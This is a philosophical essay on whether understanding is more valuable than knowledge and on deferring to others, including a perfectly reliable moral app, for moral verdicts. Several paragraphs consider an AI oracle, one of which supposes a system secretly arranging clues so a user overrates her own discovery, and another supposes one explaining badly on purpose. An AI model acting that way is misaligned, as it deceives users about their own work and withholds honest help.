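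Linda Zagzebski values understanding because people can tell by reflection that they have it. A person may know something without knowing that they know it, she writes, but it is "impossible to understand without understanding one understands". People who understand therefore have less to fear from sceptics. The psychologist and philosopher J. D. Trout has given many examples of people who were sure they understood but didn't, including those who believed in black bile. Grimm makes a more modest claim, that people can tell how their own picture of a thing fits together but not whether it is accurate. Being able to reflect on one's understanding is therefore most valuable in subjects such as mathematics, where people can often check every step.

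Duncan Pritchard's argument does not depend on what a person can tell from the inside. In order, it runs:

1. An achievement, meaning a success that comes from a person's own ability, is valuable for its own sake.
2. Understanding always involves a strong achievement, and not just an easy success.
3. Knowledge does not always involve an achievement.
4. So understanding always has a value for its own sake that knowledge can lack.

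The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the claim about achievements with the example of a surgeon with a failing memory who forgets which blood vessel to use in a heart bypass and happens to pick a suitable one. The patient is as well off as if the surgeon had remembered, but people value the operation differently when they learn that it succeeded by luck. Similarly, a stolen Olympic medal lacks the kind of value that a medal has for the athlete who won it. These examples concern only the value that a success has *as* an achievement. Counting the blades of grass on a lawn may have very little of this value, and the skill that goes into planning an atrocity does not make it less terrible.

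Pritchard illustrates knowledge without achievement with a visitor to Chicago who asks a local the way to the Sears Tower. The visitor now knows the way, but most of the credit belongs to the local. An oracle's users are usually in the visitor's position.

It is much less clear that understanding *always* takes a strong achievement. When an adult grasps the fire chief's explanation, Grimm says, the chief deserves most of the credit for its being true. If the chief had blamed a cigarette, the adult would have accepted that just as readily. Grimm tries to rescue the argument by crediting the adult with the grasp and the chief with the accuracy. But in Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads an uneducated slave boy through a geometrical proof one question at a time, and even the boy's grasp seems to owe more to Socrates than to the boy himself. Some understanding is also very easy, as when someone sees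 a knee hit a table and understands why the coffee spilled. Whiting, in *Epistemic value and achievement*, also rejects Pritchard's explanation. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, deny that understanding why something is so always takes a strong achievement, and look for the special value in understanding a whole subject.

Gaining knowledge can be an achievement too. A detective who identifies a murderer after months of inquiry has surely achieved more than the person who saw the coffee spill. So Pritchard's argument seems to identify something good about how people sometimes reach an answer or an explanation, but it doesn't show that this good is specific to understanding.

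### The reply that only truth matters

Veritists hold that truth is the only basic good in inquiry, and that anything else is good for inquiry because of its relation to truth. Pritchard (2021) recalls in *In Defence of Veritism* that epistemologists once took this for granted, though many now reject it. Hu (2021) defends a version in *The Epistemic Value of Understanding-why* on which understanding contains true beliefs and leads to more of them. The father of the boy at the fire, for example, will form more true beliefs about other fires than his son. If this is the whole value of understanding, an oracle that answers every question about fires gives the son most of what he lacks.

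Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Stephen Grimm objected with a story about a fire investigator and her apprentice. The investigator takes the apprentice to some simple fire scenes and explains what each sign means. She answers every question, down to the chemistry and physics of fire, until she can only say, "Can't you see that this is what will happen?" The apprentice believes everything she has said, but only the investigator can read a complicated new scene. If the two share exactly the same beliefs and one is better off as an inquirer, then true beliefs can't be the only thing that matters.

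Hu denies that the apprentice could share all of the other person's beliefs and still grasp nothing. Anyone who knows that wiring caused a fire can rule out at least a few alternatives, as Sliwa also stressed, and so can say what would have happened in a few other circumstances. On Grimm's own account, that ability is a rudimentary grasp.

One could object that the apprentice merely grasps less. Hu replies that understanding also requires assent. A sceptic might grasp a theory of fire perfectly and apply it to every case without believing it. The investigator believes that what she grasps is accurate. The apprentice doesn't know exactly what she grasps, so he can't fully share that belief. The two therefore have different beliefs after all, and Hu thinks that this extra true belief, along with others that understanding brings, explains why the investigator is better off.

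This is a clever answer, but it seems to put the value in an odd place. The investigator's position is enviable because she can read a new scene, and her belief that her own grasp is accurate seems like a minor addition. Counting true beliefs also creates a problem. Suppose one person sees why odd numbers add up to squares, and so has a dozen true beliefs that another person, who has only the formula, lacks. The second person could make up the difference by asking an oracle for a dozen bus times. A veritist can reasonably reply that truths about why things are so count for more than bus times, but the most likely explanation is that they tie other truths together, which is close to what Kvanvig and Grimm said was valuable.

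Pritchard now defends veritism himself, and his version avoids the counting. In *Understanding and veritism* (2024), he imagines an expert who gives someone a correct answer that makes no sense to them. The person knows the answer is right, but it seems they should keep inquiring until they understand it. He thinks that anyone who properly cares about truth will want to do so. In *Veritic Desire* (2021), he describes the wish to understand the fundamental nature of reality as a refinement of a cruder drive for truth, rather than a separate desire added to it. *Veritism and the Goal of Inquiry*, his reply to Catherine Elgin, likewise gives understanding a subject a core role in inquiry while keeping truth fundamental.

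Grimm comes fairly close to this view when he suggests that people who think truth is the only basic good should say that the good is a mind that accurately reflects the world, of which true beliefs are only one part. He also allows that there may be a separate good, the satisfaction of making sense of one's own experience, which even an astrologer has. It is harder to see this satisfaction as worth much, because most astrologers who learned that the stars had nothing to do with their lives would think they had been missing something all along.

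So the two sides mostly disagree about whether to call the value of a good grasp a kind of truth. A veritist who counts only true beliefs really disagrees with Grimm, but one like the later Pritchard would give an oracle's users much the same advice as Grimm would. Pritchard also separates the value a state has for inquiry from the value it might have in a person's life, so a veritist can still put understanding on Griffin's list.

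### Having it and having reached it

When people say that understanding must be earned, they may be thinking of two different goods: having the understanding and having reached it by one's own thinking. Lynch points out in *Understanding and Coming to Understand* that the word "understanding" covers both a state of mind and the act that brings it about.

Lynch thinks coming to understand something is a creative act. It produces an idea that is new and useful to the person, takes some imagination, and comes with a feeling of surprise. The idea doesn't have to be new to anyone else. In an example Lynch borrows from Margaret Boden, a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. She is being creative even though Shakespeare thought of it first. In the same way, a child who suddenly sees why 0.150 is smaller than 0.5 has made a discovery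 of her own, and so has someone who comes to see why another person's proof works. People value creativity for its own sake, and Lynch thinks this helps explain why they value understanding.

Five people who all correctly believe that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² can have different combinations of these goods.

Anna got the formula from an oracle. Bill saw why the formula holds after the oracle explained it with L-shapes. Carol worked it out after the oracle suggested drawing the numbers as dots. Dan worked it out with no help. Ellen had never thought about it, but overnight a surgeon altered her brain so that she understands the formula exactly as Dan does. She can explain it, add up the even numbers and work out which numbers add up to cubes. Nobody can perform such an operation, but Ellen's case separates having an understanding from having reached it more clearly than any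 real case does.

The table shows which good each of the five people has on each theory. The first column covers Hu's veritism. The second covers Kvanvig's order, Zagzebski's openness and Grimm's mirroring, which give the same results for all five people. The remaining columns cover Pritchard's original theory, Lynch's theory and Bradford's theory. On Bradford's theory, an achievement is a difficult process that a person carries out competently and that ends in some product.

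| Person | Truth only | Order, openness or mirroring | Strong achievement | Creative act | Difficulty and competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: told the answer | A few truths | Neither | Neither | Neither | No achievement |
| Bill: told why, and grasps it | More truths | Having it | Both, if grasping it took real skill | Both | Reaching it, if it was hard to follow |
| Carol: worked it out with hints | More truths | Having it | Both, but she shares the credit | Both | Reaching it, if it was hard |
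| Dan: found it alone | More truths | Having it | Both | Both | Reaching it, if it was hard |
| Ellen: had it implanted | More truths | Having it | Neither | Neither | No achievement |

Bill is the most important case for an AI oracle because he shows what a good explanation can produce. If understanding is earned when a person reaches it at least partly by their own reasoning, then Bill earned his, because he had to see for himself that each L fits around the square before it. Carol did more of the reasoning, but how much more depends on the hints. "Try drawing it" leaves her nearly all of the work, while twenty hints that each leave one small step would put her in the position of the slave boy in the *Meno*.

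The theories disagree most sharply about Ellen. Pritchard's original argument implies that she doesn't understand the rule, because her grasp of it is the surgeon's success rather than her own. Lynch reaches the same conclusion by defining understanding partly by its origin, as a belief that a person holds because they grasped how things depend on one another. He compares this with visual beliefs, which are visual partly because they came from visual experience. On this account, what Ellen has works exactly like understanding but isn't understanding, because she didn't get it by grasping those dependencies.

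This is difficult to accept. Ellen can do everything on Alison Hills's list as well as Dan can. If the hospital lost its records and both of them forgot the past week, no question about odd numbers would show which of them had had the operation. A teacher who needed someone to explain the rule to a class would have no reason to prefer Dan. Origins do matter to people, and a perfect copy of a Rembrandt isn't a Rembrandt, but it is still a painting. It seems better to say that Ellen understands the rule but did not reach that understanding herself.

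Ellen could also be misled in a way Zagzebski's argument overlooks. An implanted theory of black bile might be just as coherent and feel just as clear. She can check each step about the odd numbers herself, but she would have to trust the surgeon about a theory of disease, just as Anna trusts the oracle.

Ellen can also start working things out for herself straight away. If the surgeon gave her only the drawing and she works out the cubes, she has done that part herself. This is so even if she used abilities that the surgeon gave her, since Dan got many of his from his parents and teachers. So the contents of the implant matter a great deal. An implant that improved Ellen's memory or concentration would leave her with discoveries to make, but one that contained the finished theory would not. Carter and Pritchard draw on a related idea in *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, where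 they argue for an account of mental enhancement based on cognitive achievement rather than the accumulation of knowledge. They defend it against an objection based on the work of Leon Kass and Michael Sandel, two critics of enhancement.

### Whether effort adds value

If having reached an understanding is a good of its own, people might get more of that good by working harder. Bradford's theory is the most developed case for this. She begins with achievements that produce nothing of value, such as running a marathon in record time. Climbing Mount Everest does nothing for anyone, yet it is a great achievement because it is difficult, while going up by helicopter is not. Difficulty varies from person to person, so tying one's shoes is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people.

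Bradford requires competence as well as difficulty, because a person can struggle for years with no idea what they are doing. The process doesn't have to be likely to succeed, and luck can play a part, as it did in the discovery of penicillin.

In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) explains why difficulty would be good. She is a perfectionist, meaning that she thinks a good human life consists in exercising characteristic human capacities well. Perfectionists usually give reason as the main example. Bradford adds the will, which people exercise whenever they do something difficult. She concludes that achievements are good because their difficulty exercises the will and the competence they involve exercises reason.

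On this theory, the harder it was for someone to understand something, the greater their achievement. If Bill struggled for an afternoon to follow the oracle's explanation, and Dan idly noticed the L-shapes while looking at some floor tiles, then Bill achieved more. This usefully corrects the idea that only discovery counts, because people who follow a hard proof to the end have achieved something even when the proof is somebody else's.

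Easy understanding is a harder case for Bradford's theory. Lynch retells a story, probably untrue, that Descartes was lying in bed late one morning, watching a fly, when he realized he could give its position by its distances from the walls and ceiling. If the idea came to him with little effort, then under Bradford's theory he deserves little credit for it, apart from the work that had prepared him. Her book discusses a similar case, a violinist who plays an extremely hard piece perfectly and without much effort. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she considers the idea that the piece is difficult because it is complex, but rejects it because speaking one's native language is also extremely complex and is easy.

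Suppose Dan needed a week to find the drawing and his sister saw it in a minute. Dan put in more effort and may deserve more praise for persistence. But his sister has no reason to wish she had been slower, as she might if the extra effort would have been good for her. *Not Always Worth the Effort (2019)* argues that Bradford's focus on the will is too narrow, and that an achievement is an activity that fully exercises any of a range of human capacities. The sister's insight could then be as great an achievement as Dan's week of work, since it fully exercised her reason.

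Bradford can still say that effort adds *something*. She points to people who bake their own bread when they could easily buy better, and who spend their free time on difficult hobbies for their own sake. Many people also solve crosswords with the solution printed on the next page. But they wouldn't want the clues smudged, even though this would make the puzzle harder, because the effort they value is working out the answers. This suggests that effort adds value to understanding mainly when it goes into seeing how things fit together, and that most of the value comes from the thinking. Bradford also doesn't hold that people should make their lives harder at every chance. She says that nobody has to wash their clothes by hand, partly because there are more valuable achievements to pursue.

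Bradford's theory also raises a problem for Pritchard's claim that understanding is *always* an achievement. She argues that knowledge can't be an achievement by its nature, because achievement takes competence and competence already involves knowledge. Competence also seems to involve some understanding of what one is doing. If so, a person must understand some things before they can achieve anything, so not all of their understanding can be an achievement. Dan's discovery can still be an achievement, since he made it using what he already understood about squares.

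### What an optimizing system could provide

An AI system might try, without waiting to be asked, to give people's lives as much as possible of whatever is worth having. It could supply true answers without limit. It could also give many people understanding, if optimists about testimony are right that explanations can convey it. But it could not work something out for people and have them still be the ones who worked it out, because they would not have done the part it did for them. It could only give them more opportunity to do so themselves, by giving a hint and then waiting, or by taking over dull work so that they had time to think.

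How much room it should make depends on the theory. Suppose a student has a hundred hours. She needs one hour to follow an explanation of a topic and ten hours to work it out from hints, and she understands it equally well either way. She can understand a hundred topics by explanation or ten by working them out. Suppose also that understanding a topic is worth 1 and having worked it out is worth a further *r*. The hundred explained topics are then worth 100, and the ten she works out are worth 10 × (1 + *r*), so working things out is the better plan only if *r* is greater than 9.

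For someone who values only true beliefs, *r* is zero and the system should explain everything, unless it can use implants, which would be quicker. Kvanvig, Zagzebski and Grimm give no reason to object to the implants either, provided that they are accurate. Lynch would object, since he writes that "Understanding can't be outsourced". But on his theory a student performs a creative act when she grasps an explanation, so she gets much of the value of *r* from explanations too. He would therefore probably want the system to explain a lot.

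If the student finds an hour of explanations as strenuous as an hour of problems, both plans take equal effort, and the explanations leave her understanding far more. But the better the system gets at explaining, the less effort she needs to follow it. On Bradford's theory, a perfectly clear explanation would therefore give her the understanding and take away most of the achievement. A system designed only to promote achievement might explain things badly on purpose, which would raise the same problem as the smudged crossword.

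These totals are only rough, since the hundredth topic is probably worth less to the student than the first. The sensible plan for most people would be to accept explanations for most things and work out for themselves a few that they care about. Doing so would still be worthwhile even though the system knows the answers, just as people still climb Everest although helicopters exist. If an oracle already had Dan's rule, he would lose the chance to be the first to find it, and his discovery would be less useful to others, but his week of work would take just as much thought.

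Giving people time to think helps only if they are willing to use it. Turner (2022), in *Neuromedia, cognitive offloading, and intellectual perseverance*, considers a future device that links the brain directly to a source of information, and warns that it could make people less disposed to persist with hard problems. If that is right, most users who have had instant answers from a system for years might not want time to think when it is offered.

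The system could arrange discoveries in secret, for example by leaving some L-shaped tiles on Carol's desk and letting her believe she had found the rule without help. She would understand the rule and would have done some real thinking, but she would overestimate how much of the discovery was her own. If reaching an answer oneself is worth wanting, she would presumably want to know about the tiles.

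## Taking moral answers on trust

It seems odder to ask someone whether eating meat is wrong and simply believe the answer than to do the same when asking a stranger when the next train leaves. The best-known example of taking a moral answer on trust comes from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but has recently realized that eating it raises moral issues. Rather than think about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes this because she knows that the friend is normally reliable. Suppose that the friend is right.

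This is a case of pure moral deference, which means accepting a moral verdict on someone's word alone while already knowing the relevant non-moral facts. It is odd because Eleanor may know as much about pigs as her friend does, yet she lets the friend decide what is wrong. Nobody would mind if she had trusted a well-informed friend about whether pigs feel pain and then drawn her own moral conclusion, or if she had listened to the friend's moral opinion and decided for herself whether it was sound.

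Some cases of pure deference seem worse than others. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines someone who believes in honesty and in honouring parents, and asks a priest which matters more when the two conflict. Howell finds it more troubling if the person asks the priest which values to have in the first place.

Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that the people who object to Eleanor's deference want her to make up her own mind. This counts against the sceptical explanation that deference seems odd because there are no moral truths to learn, since in that case she ought to stop making moral judgements altogether. The difficulty of telling who is reliable about morality can't be the whole explanation either, because Eleanor has the same difficulty with her own judgement. Howell adds the case of a man with amnesia who discovers that he used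 to think abortion was wrong. He would happily rely on his former self for his wife's name, but it would be strange for him to readopt the moral view on the same basis, even though nobody is trying to mislead him.

Sarah McGrath argues that all this is a puzzle for moral realists, who believe in moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If such facts exist, some people are presumably better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. Part of McGrath's explanation is that nobody can check a supposed moral expert's record without relying on their own moral judgements. Sliwa (2012) replies in *In defense of moral testimony* that nobody can check a mathematician without relying on mathematics either, yet people still trust mathematicians. Howell suggests that a person could test a source on moral questions that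 person already judges well, and then trust it on others. Rejecting realism doesn't remove the puzzle unless moral judgements only express feelings, because anyone who accepts that moral knowledge is possible has to explain why people shouldn't get it from each other.

### What Eleanor lacks

Hills agrees that Eleanor can learn something from her friend. Her argument against deferring runs roughly as follows:

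1. Eleanor can come to know, on her friend's word, that eating meat is wrong.
2. She does not thereby understand why it is wrong, because understanding takes abilities, such as judging similar cases, that people usually develop through practice.
3. People need moral understanding to justify themselves to others, to have a good character and to act in ways that have moral worth.
4. So adults who can think about moral questions have strong reasons to do so, and not to settle them by deferring.

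The need to justify oneself is easiest to see when a decision affects someone else. Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, retells an example from Philip Nickel. A friend asks you for a loan to pay his rent, and you worry that he will spend it on drugs. Your mother advises you to refuse until he has got his life together. If he asks why you won't lend to him, "because my mother told me so" is a poor answer, even if her advice is usually good, because it gives him little to argue with. He could at least dispute the claim that a loan would harm him. You might think of reasons once he asks, but Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, notes that reasons a person finds afterwards are not the ones their belief rests on.

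Hills thinks a virtuous person responds to moral reasons directly and not through other people's judgements. Such a person notices, without having to ask, that a joke has humiliated someone. They still discuss hard problems and take advice, because weighing advice is a way of using their understanding.

An action has moral worth, and so earns the person credit, when they do it for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Only the dutiful shopkeeper's action has moral worth. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he is responding to what someone said and not to whatever makes it wrong to cheat a customer.

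Howell objects to this. Suppose a priest tells Bobby and Sally that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Howell thinks Sally acts for the right reason, however she learned it. This shows that people who defer need not be merely obedient, but it doesn't fully answer Hills, because the wrongness of lying isn't what *makes* it wrong. Perhaps lying is wrong because it betrays the person who hears the lie, and Sally may never have thought about that person.

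Sliwa's answer is better. She describes a man who can't decide whether to save a drowning child because doing so would ruin his expensive new suit. He phones a friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Sliwa argues that phoning was itself morally worthy, since he wanted to get the answer right and had reason to think his friend would judge better. If the rescue has less than full moral worth, this is because of his ignorance, and he would have been just as ignorant if he had refused to phone. She adds that worrying about his credit is as strange as worrying about whether a poor swimmer gets full credit for shouting to a friend to jump in. Hills could accept nearly all of this and still say that a better man would not have needed to phone.

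In 2007 Robert Hopkins reached a stricter conclusion, which Boyd quotes. Hopkins accepts that testimony can make moral knowledge available, but says "one should not exploit that resource", because people are morally required to grasp the moral grounds of their beliefs for themselves. Hills thinks understanding is also a legitimate aim of inquiry, so a person can rationally pass up some knowledge to pursue it.

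Hopkins's requirement is hard to follow in practice. Eleanor has just learned from a reliable friend that she shouldn't eat the steak in front of her, but she hasn't worked out why. It would be perverse for her to eat it just because she doesn't yet have a right to believe she shouldn't. Howell notes that people can defer in what they do without deferring in what they believe, so she could leave the steak as a precaution. But if she has good enough reason to act as though her friend is right, it is unclear what she gains by not believing it. The requirement seems more plausible if it means she should go on to look for the grounds.

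### Google Morals

Eleanor's friend is only *normally* reliable, so some of the unease about Eleanor may come from the chance of a mistake. Howell removes this chance by imagining Google Morals, an app that never errs and answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. Its user, Gary, wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his intuitions, has no patience for moral theory, and fears that he would make some subtle error even if he studied it. So he looks up every moral question and does what the app says. He doesn't need moral understanding even for new cases, since he can look those up too. Something still seems wrong with Gary, although he will act better than most people.

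Howell doesn't think that a lack of understanding fully explains what is wrong, and he uses several imaginary people to show why. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. He asks the app whether causing needless pain is bad and whether one may hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, works out the rest from answers like these, and can defend his conclusions for hours. Alastair reasons just as well, from strong intuitions of his own, but a subtle error has led him to a false conclusion. He lacks understanding because his conclusion is false. Ursula has no theories and cannot follow sophisticated ethical explanations, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Howell sees something good in both Alastair and Ursula that Urkel lacks, even though Urkel is the one who has understanding.

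Howell explains this through virtue, which he describes as a reliable disposition to act, feel and believe in certain ways, each supporting the others. A generous person gives, wants to give, thinks giving is good and doesn't resent it afterwards. Gary can learn from the app that he should give money to the poor without wanting to or feeling anything for them. Howell compares him to someone who accepts on an expert's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera but gets nothing out of it. Gary's new belief may also have so little connection to his other moral beliefs that he wouldn't notice if they conflicted. When he does give, his action shows that he wants to get moral questions right, but not that he is generous.

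On this account, Gary's *act* of looking up the answer need not be wrong. Howell thinks that sociopaths should often defer to other people, and that small children have to. But a person is less than ideal if they need the app, or have used it for so long that their own feelings and judgement have never developed. This also helps to explain why moral questions differ from train times, which nobody needs to have any particular feelings about.

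Hills replies that people who judge for themselves can have the same faults. Someone might "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much, or hold a view on stem cell research unconnected to their other moral beliefs. But a belief taken from someone else might fit perfectly with a person's other beliefs and move them to act. This is true, but Howell needs only the weaker claim that deference makes these faults more likely. That seems probable for Gary, who asks about everything, and much less probable for someone who asks once a year.

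### The case for deferring

Sliwa thinks that examples like Eleanor and the man at the lake make moral deference look more unusual than it is. In her example, Tom and Sara are planning their wedding. Sara's family has offered money that will cover less than half the cost, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier family for more. They know his parents would be happy to pay, so they need advice only about fairness. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust and accept her answer, which hardly anyone would find disturbing.

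They have good reasons to ask. If Tom's parents don't pay, the couple will have to, so they may be too ready to think the request is fair. Their friend may also be better at recognizing unfairness. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which doctors learn by looking at many of them. People who grew up with several siblings may have had more practice with fairness than an only child, and a student from a minority group may recognize a racist remark that white classmates miss. Hills accepts a case of this kind from Karen Jones, in which Peter opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. He should believe the women he knows when they say that someone is sexist.

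Hills's main reply is that taking advice differs from deferring, because people who take advice use it to guide their own thinking. Sliwa answers that perhaps Tom and Sara should avoid more thinking, because the self-interest that made them doubt their judgement could also lead them to talk themselves out of the advice.

Sliwa then argues that something other than deference makes the disturbing cases disturbing. The man at the lake is disturbing because he doesn't already know that a child matters more than a suit. Eleanor's question is controversial, and a friend who is reliable about most things may not be reliable about this one. Similarly, if experts disagreed about whether a painting was a real Monet, its owner couldn't settle the matter by just believing one of them. In other cases, the person has a bad motive for asking, such as wanting someone to blame if things go wrong.

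Gary is a good test of this explanation. Controversy doesn't matter to him, because he knows his app is right. He isn't trying to avoid blame, and nobody could fault him for being unsure about hard questions. So if it still seems wrong for him to look up whether to eat meat and think no further about it, Sliwa's explanation is incomplete. She could say that people can't imagine a perfectly reliable app and are still reacting to the risk of error. That may be true, and reactions to imaginary apps are weak evidence anyway.

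Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, gives an example that doesn't involve an app. There is nothing wrong with letting a friend calculate the tip in a restaurant because you can't be bothered, but people expect you at least to try to think through a moral question before you hand it to someone else. This fits Sliwa's cases better than it might seem to. In another of them, Anna, a journalist leaving for a dangerous area, doesn't know how much to tell her family, and she asks a friend only after going back and forth. Eleanor asks *instead* of thinking, which may be much of why she seems worse.

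Sliwa's later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), also challenges Hills's account of understanding. Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. She says Hills's focus on explaining and drawing conclusions is too narrow and cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. On Sliwa's view Ursula has a good deal of moral understanding, which seems right. Gary's case is less clear, because he relies on his phone to tell right from wrong. If the ability has to be his own, he has very little of it, and Sliwa and Hills would agree that he is missing something important.

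David Enoch defends moral deference out of concern for the people a mistake would hurt. In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, he argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even required. For example, when a war breaks out, Enoch is easily swept up in national feeling and tends to regret it weeks later. His colleague Alon is critical from the start, and Enoch eventually comes to share his view. Enoch thinks that if he has to vote before he has calmed down, he should adopt Alon's opinion.

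Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Enoch's first judgement about a war is right 70% of the time and Alon's is right 90% of the time. By deferring, Enoch cuts his risk of voting the wrong way from 30% to 10%. If he relies on his own judgement so that his vote will have more moral worth, other people bear the extra risk. This is a powerful argument for deferring, and none of the benefits Hills describes seems large enough to outweigh it when lives are at stake.

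Knutzen agrees about such cases but thinks the argument proves too much. If every risk counted, however small, people would have to defer whenever someone else was more likely to be right, and they would always have to defer to an app like Gary's. He compares moral thinking to raising children. Parents don't have a decisive reason to hand over their child just because someone else would do a better job. However, a child may lose a great deal by leaving imperfect parents, while the people affected by a moral decision usually lose nothing if the person making it asks for help. The comparison is more convincing for minor decisions, where a mistake would do little harm and the practice is worth having.

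Enoch still thinks that deference is "fishy". According to Fileva, he thinks this is because people expect a moral judgement to be an emotional achievement as well as an intellectual one. Someone who learns that a war is unjust may be outraged that it is unjust without feeling anything about the particular things that make it so. Fileva objects that a person can conclude by reasoning that a calamity in a distant country is terrible and feel very little, without seeming to have reached the judgement improperly. This objection counts against using emotion to explain what is wrong with a single judgement, but it doesn't affect Howell's claim that a person who never felt anything would be worse off morally.

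### Whether deferring destroys understanding or postpones it

Eleanor's friend can't give her understanding, but that is a poor reason to ignore what the friend says. Before she asks, Eleanor neither knows that eating meat is wrong nor understands why. Afterwards she knows that it is wrong, and she hasn't lost any understanding. She may find the reasons more easily once she knows what conclusion they support. If she had already understood, her friend's agreement would not have taken that understanding away, and it might have kept her from giving up a correct view when she met a clever argument against it. The value of understanding does give her a reason to keep thinking about the question after accepting her friend's answer.

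Hills has an answer to this. Fritz explains in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement* that she regards another person's word as a "rival basis" for a moral belief. At best it is useless, because Eleanor needs to base her belief on the moral reasons anyway, and at worst it makes her less likely to do so. Fritz gives an example, for a different purpose, of how a person might lose understanding. Someone who believes that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong meets a professional ethicist who agrees, and is so dazzled by her that he loses track of his own reasons and from then on believes it only because she does.

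This could happen, but it doesn't have to. "Useless" also seems too strong, since Eleanor's friend gives her a true belief to act on while she is still thinking. A different risk is that someone who already knows the answer will accept the first argument that leads to it, even if the argument is bad.

Knutzen thinks the debate has paid too much attention to how people first get their moral beliefs and too little to why they keep them. Suppose you tell him how far arctic foxes range in Kamchatka, and also that it would be wrong to hunt them to extinction. Nobody will mind if twenty years later he still believes the facts about their range only because you told him, but it is disappointing if your word is still his only reason for the moral belief. But if he woke up one night with a moral belief and then found good reasons for it, it wouldn't matter where it came from.

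This seems to be the best way to state the objection to deferring, and it makes the objection much milder. The objection also has exceptions. Knutzen notes that a person needs to be capable of the relevant thinking, and that moral reflection takes time that might do more good elsewhere. Someone who works long shifts in a hospital, for example, may have better uses for their time than working out exactly why promises bind.

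Knutzen also doubts that understanding is the right aim, because it is so hard to achieve. If the reason not to defer is the chance of understanding, then people have less reason to think for themselves about hard topics, and people with less education have less reason to do so in general, which he finds hard to accept. He appeals instead to goods that are easier to achieve, such as being able to justify oneself, skill at moral reasoning, and knowing the point of rules that others will hold one to. But a person who made progress on all of these would be acquiring the abilities that Hills lists, so the practical difference is small. It matters mainly for someone who thinks hard about a moral question and never reaches the right answer. Knutzen can say that the effort was worthwhile, which is hard to explain if only full understanding has value.

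### When the verdict comes with its reasons

Eleanor's friend gave her only a verdict. Most friends would also give a reason, and so would most answer systems if asked. Jones and Schroeter (2014) note that people have a weaker sense that something is wrong when the hearer of a moral verdict also learns the reason for it.

Andreas Mogensen, whom Boyd quotes, doubts that being told the reason for a moral verdict, as well as the verdict itself, makes a real difference. If Danielle's friend tells her that a war is unjust and why, and she trusts the friend about both, this seems no better than trusting the friend about the verdict alone. Hills would agree, because Danielle could accept a statement of the reason without being able to use it.

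Boyd argues that in morality, as with his baseball fan, what a hearer gains from testimony depends on what they already grasp. He calls testimony *cooperative* when the hearer's existing beliefs and reasons play a significant part in explaining and justifying what they come to understand. For example, Sascha already understands why it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, and orders cuttlefish in a restaurant. When his sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't, because cuttlefish are really smart, he understands why he shouldn't eat them. Danielle's own views play almost no part, so she doesn't gain this kind of understanding.

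The cuttlefish example isn't ideal, because Audrey's remark about intelligence is a fact of zoology, and Sascha could have worked out the rest from that. Boyd replies that Audrey is also making a moral claim. She is, but that claim may not be what helps Sascha. Boyd's other example avoids this problem. Sarah understands that she shouldn't hit her sister, because it hurts, but has never considered that the same might be true of her brother. After she hits him, her mother tells her that it's just as wrong to hit him as to hit her sister. Her mother is making a moral comparison, not adding a new fact about brothers, and Sarah already has the reasons she needs to make sense of it.

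Someone could object that morality requires people to reach their understanding on their own. Boyd answers that nobody does this entirely, since everyone gets many moral beliefs from family and friends, and that it would be absurd to deny moral worth to a person who had done only 49% of the thinking. Fileva thinks that people who see the reasons for themselves are no longer deferring. She and Boyd disagree about whether the belief still rests on testimony, but both would be satisfied if Eleanor heard that pigs on farms suffer as her dog would and saw what follows from that.

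It is harder to explain how much a reason matters than to explain that it is relevant. Eric Wiland, as Knutzen reports, distinguishes deferring about which reasons bear on a question from deferring about how to weigh them. Anna, the journalist, already knows that her family will worry if she tells them where she is going and that hiding it might amount to lying. If her friend says that honesty matters more here, Anna learns no new consideration, and she may have to take the weighing on trust. It might help more if the friend asked how Anna would feel if her brother hid a serious illness to spare her worry, since she might then feel the weight of honesty for herself. If she doesn't, it is hard to think of a further statement that would make her feel it.

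Dishaw's *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024) uses Anna to question an assumption behind most of this debate, that moral understanding always means understanding why some moral claim is true. In this version, Anna thinks carefully and decides to lie to her family, when she should tell them the truth. She can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't, and she doesn't even believe that telling the truth is right. Yet she obviously understands a good deal about her situation. Dishaw says she understands how certain considerations *bear on what to do*. She correctly counts her family's worry as a reason to keep quiet and the dishonesty as a reason to tell them.

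A person can also have a perfect explanation without this sort of understanding. Dishaw describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price enormously. He knows this would be wrong, and he can explain that it would be unjustifiable to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. But he doesn't see the wrongness as a reason not to do it, and he goes ahead. He isn't weak-willed, because he never concludes that he shouldn't raise the price.

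You don't need a theory to understand how a consideration bears on what to do. If you are deciding between staying in bed and going jogging, and remember that you promised to help a friend move, you will start thinking about what to wear for lifting furniture. You understand how the promise bears on what you should do even if you have no idea why promises create obligations. Dishaw doesn't give a full account of this kind of understanding, but suggests that people who have it must see the consideration as important and be disposed to use it well when they deliberate.

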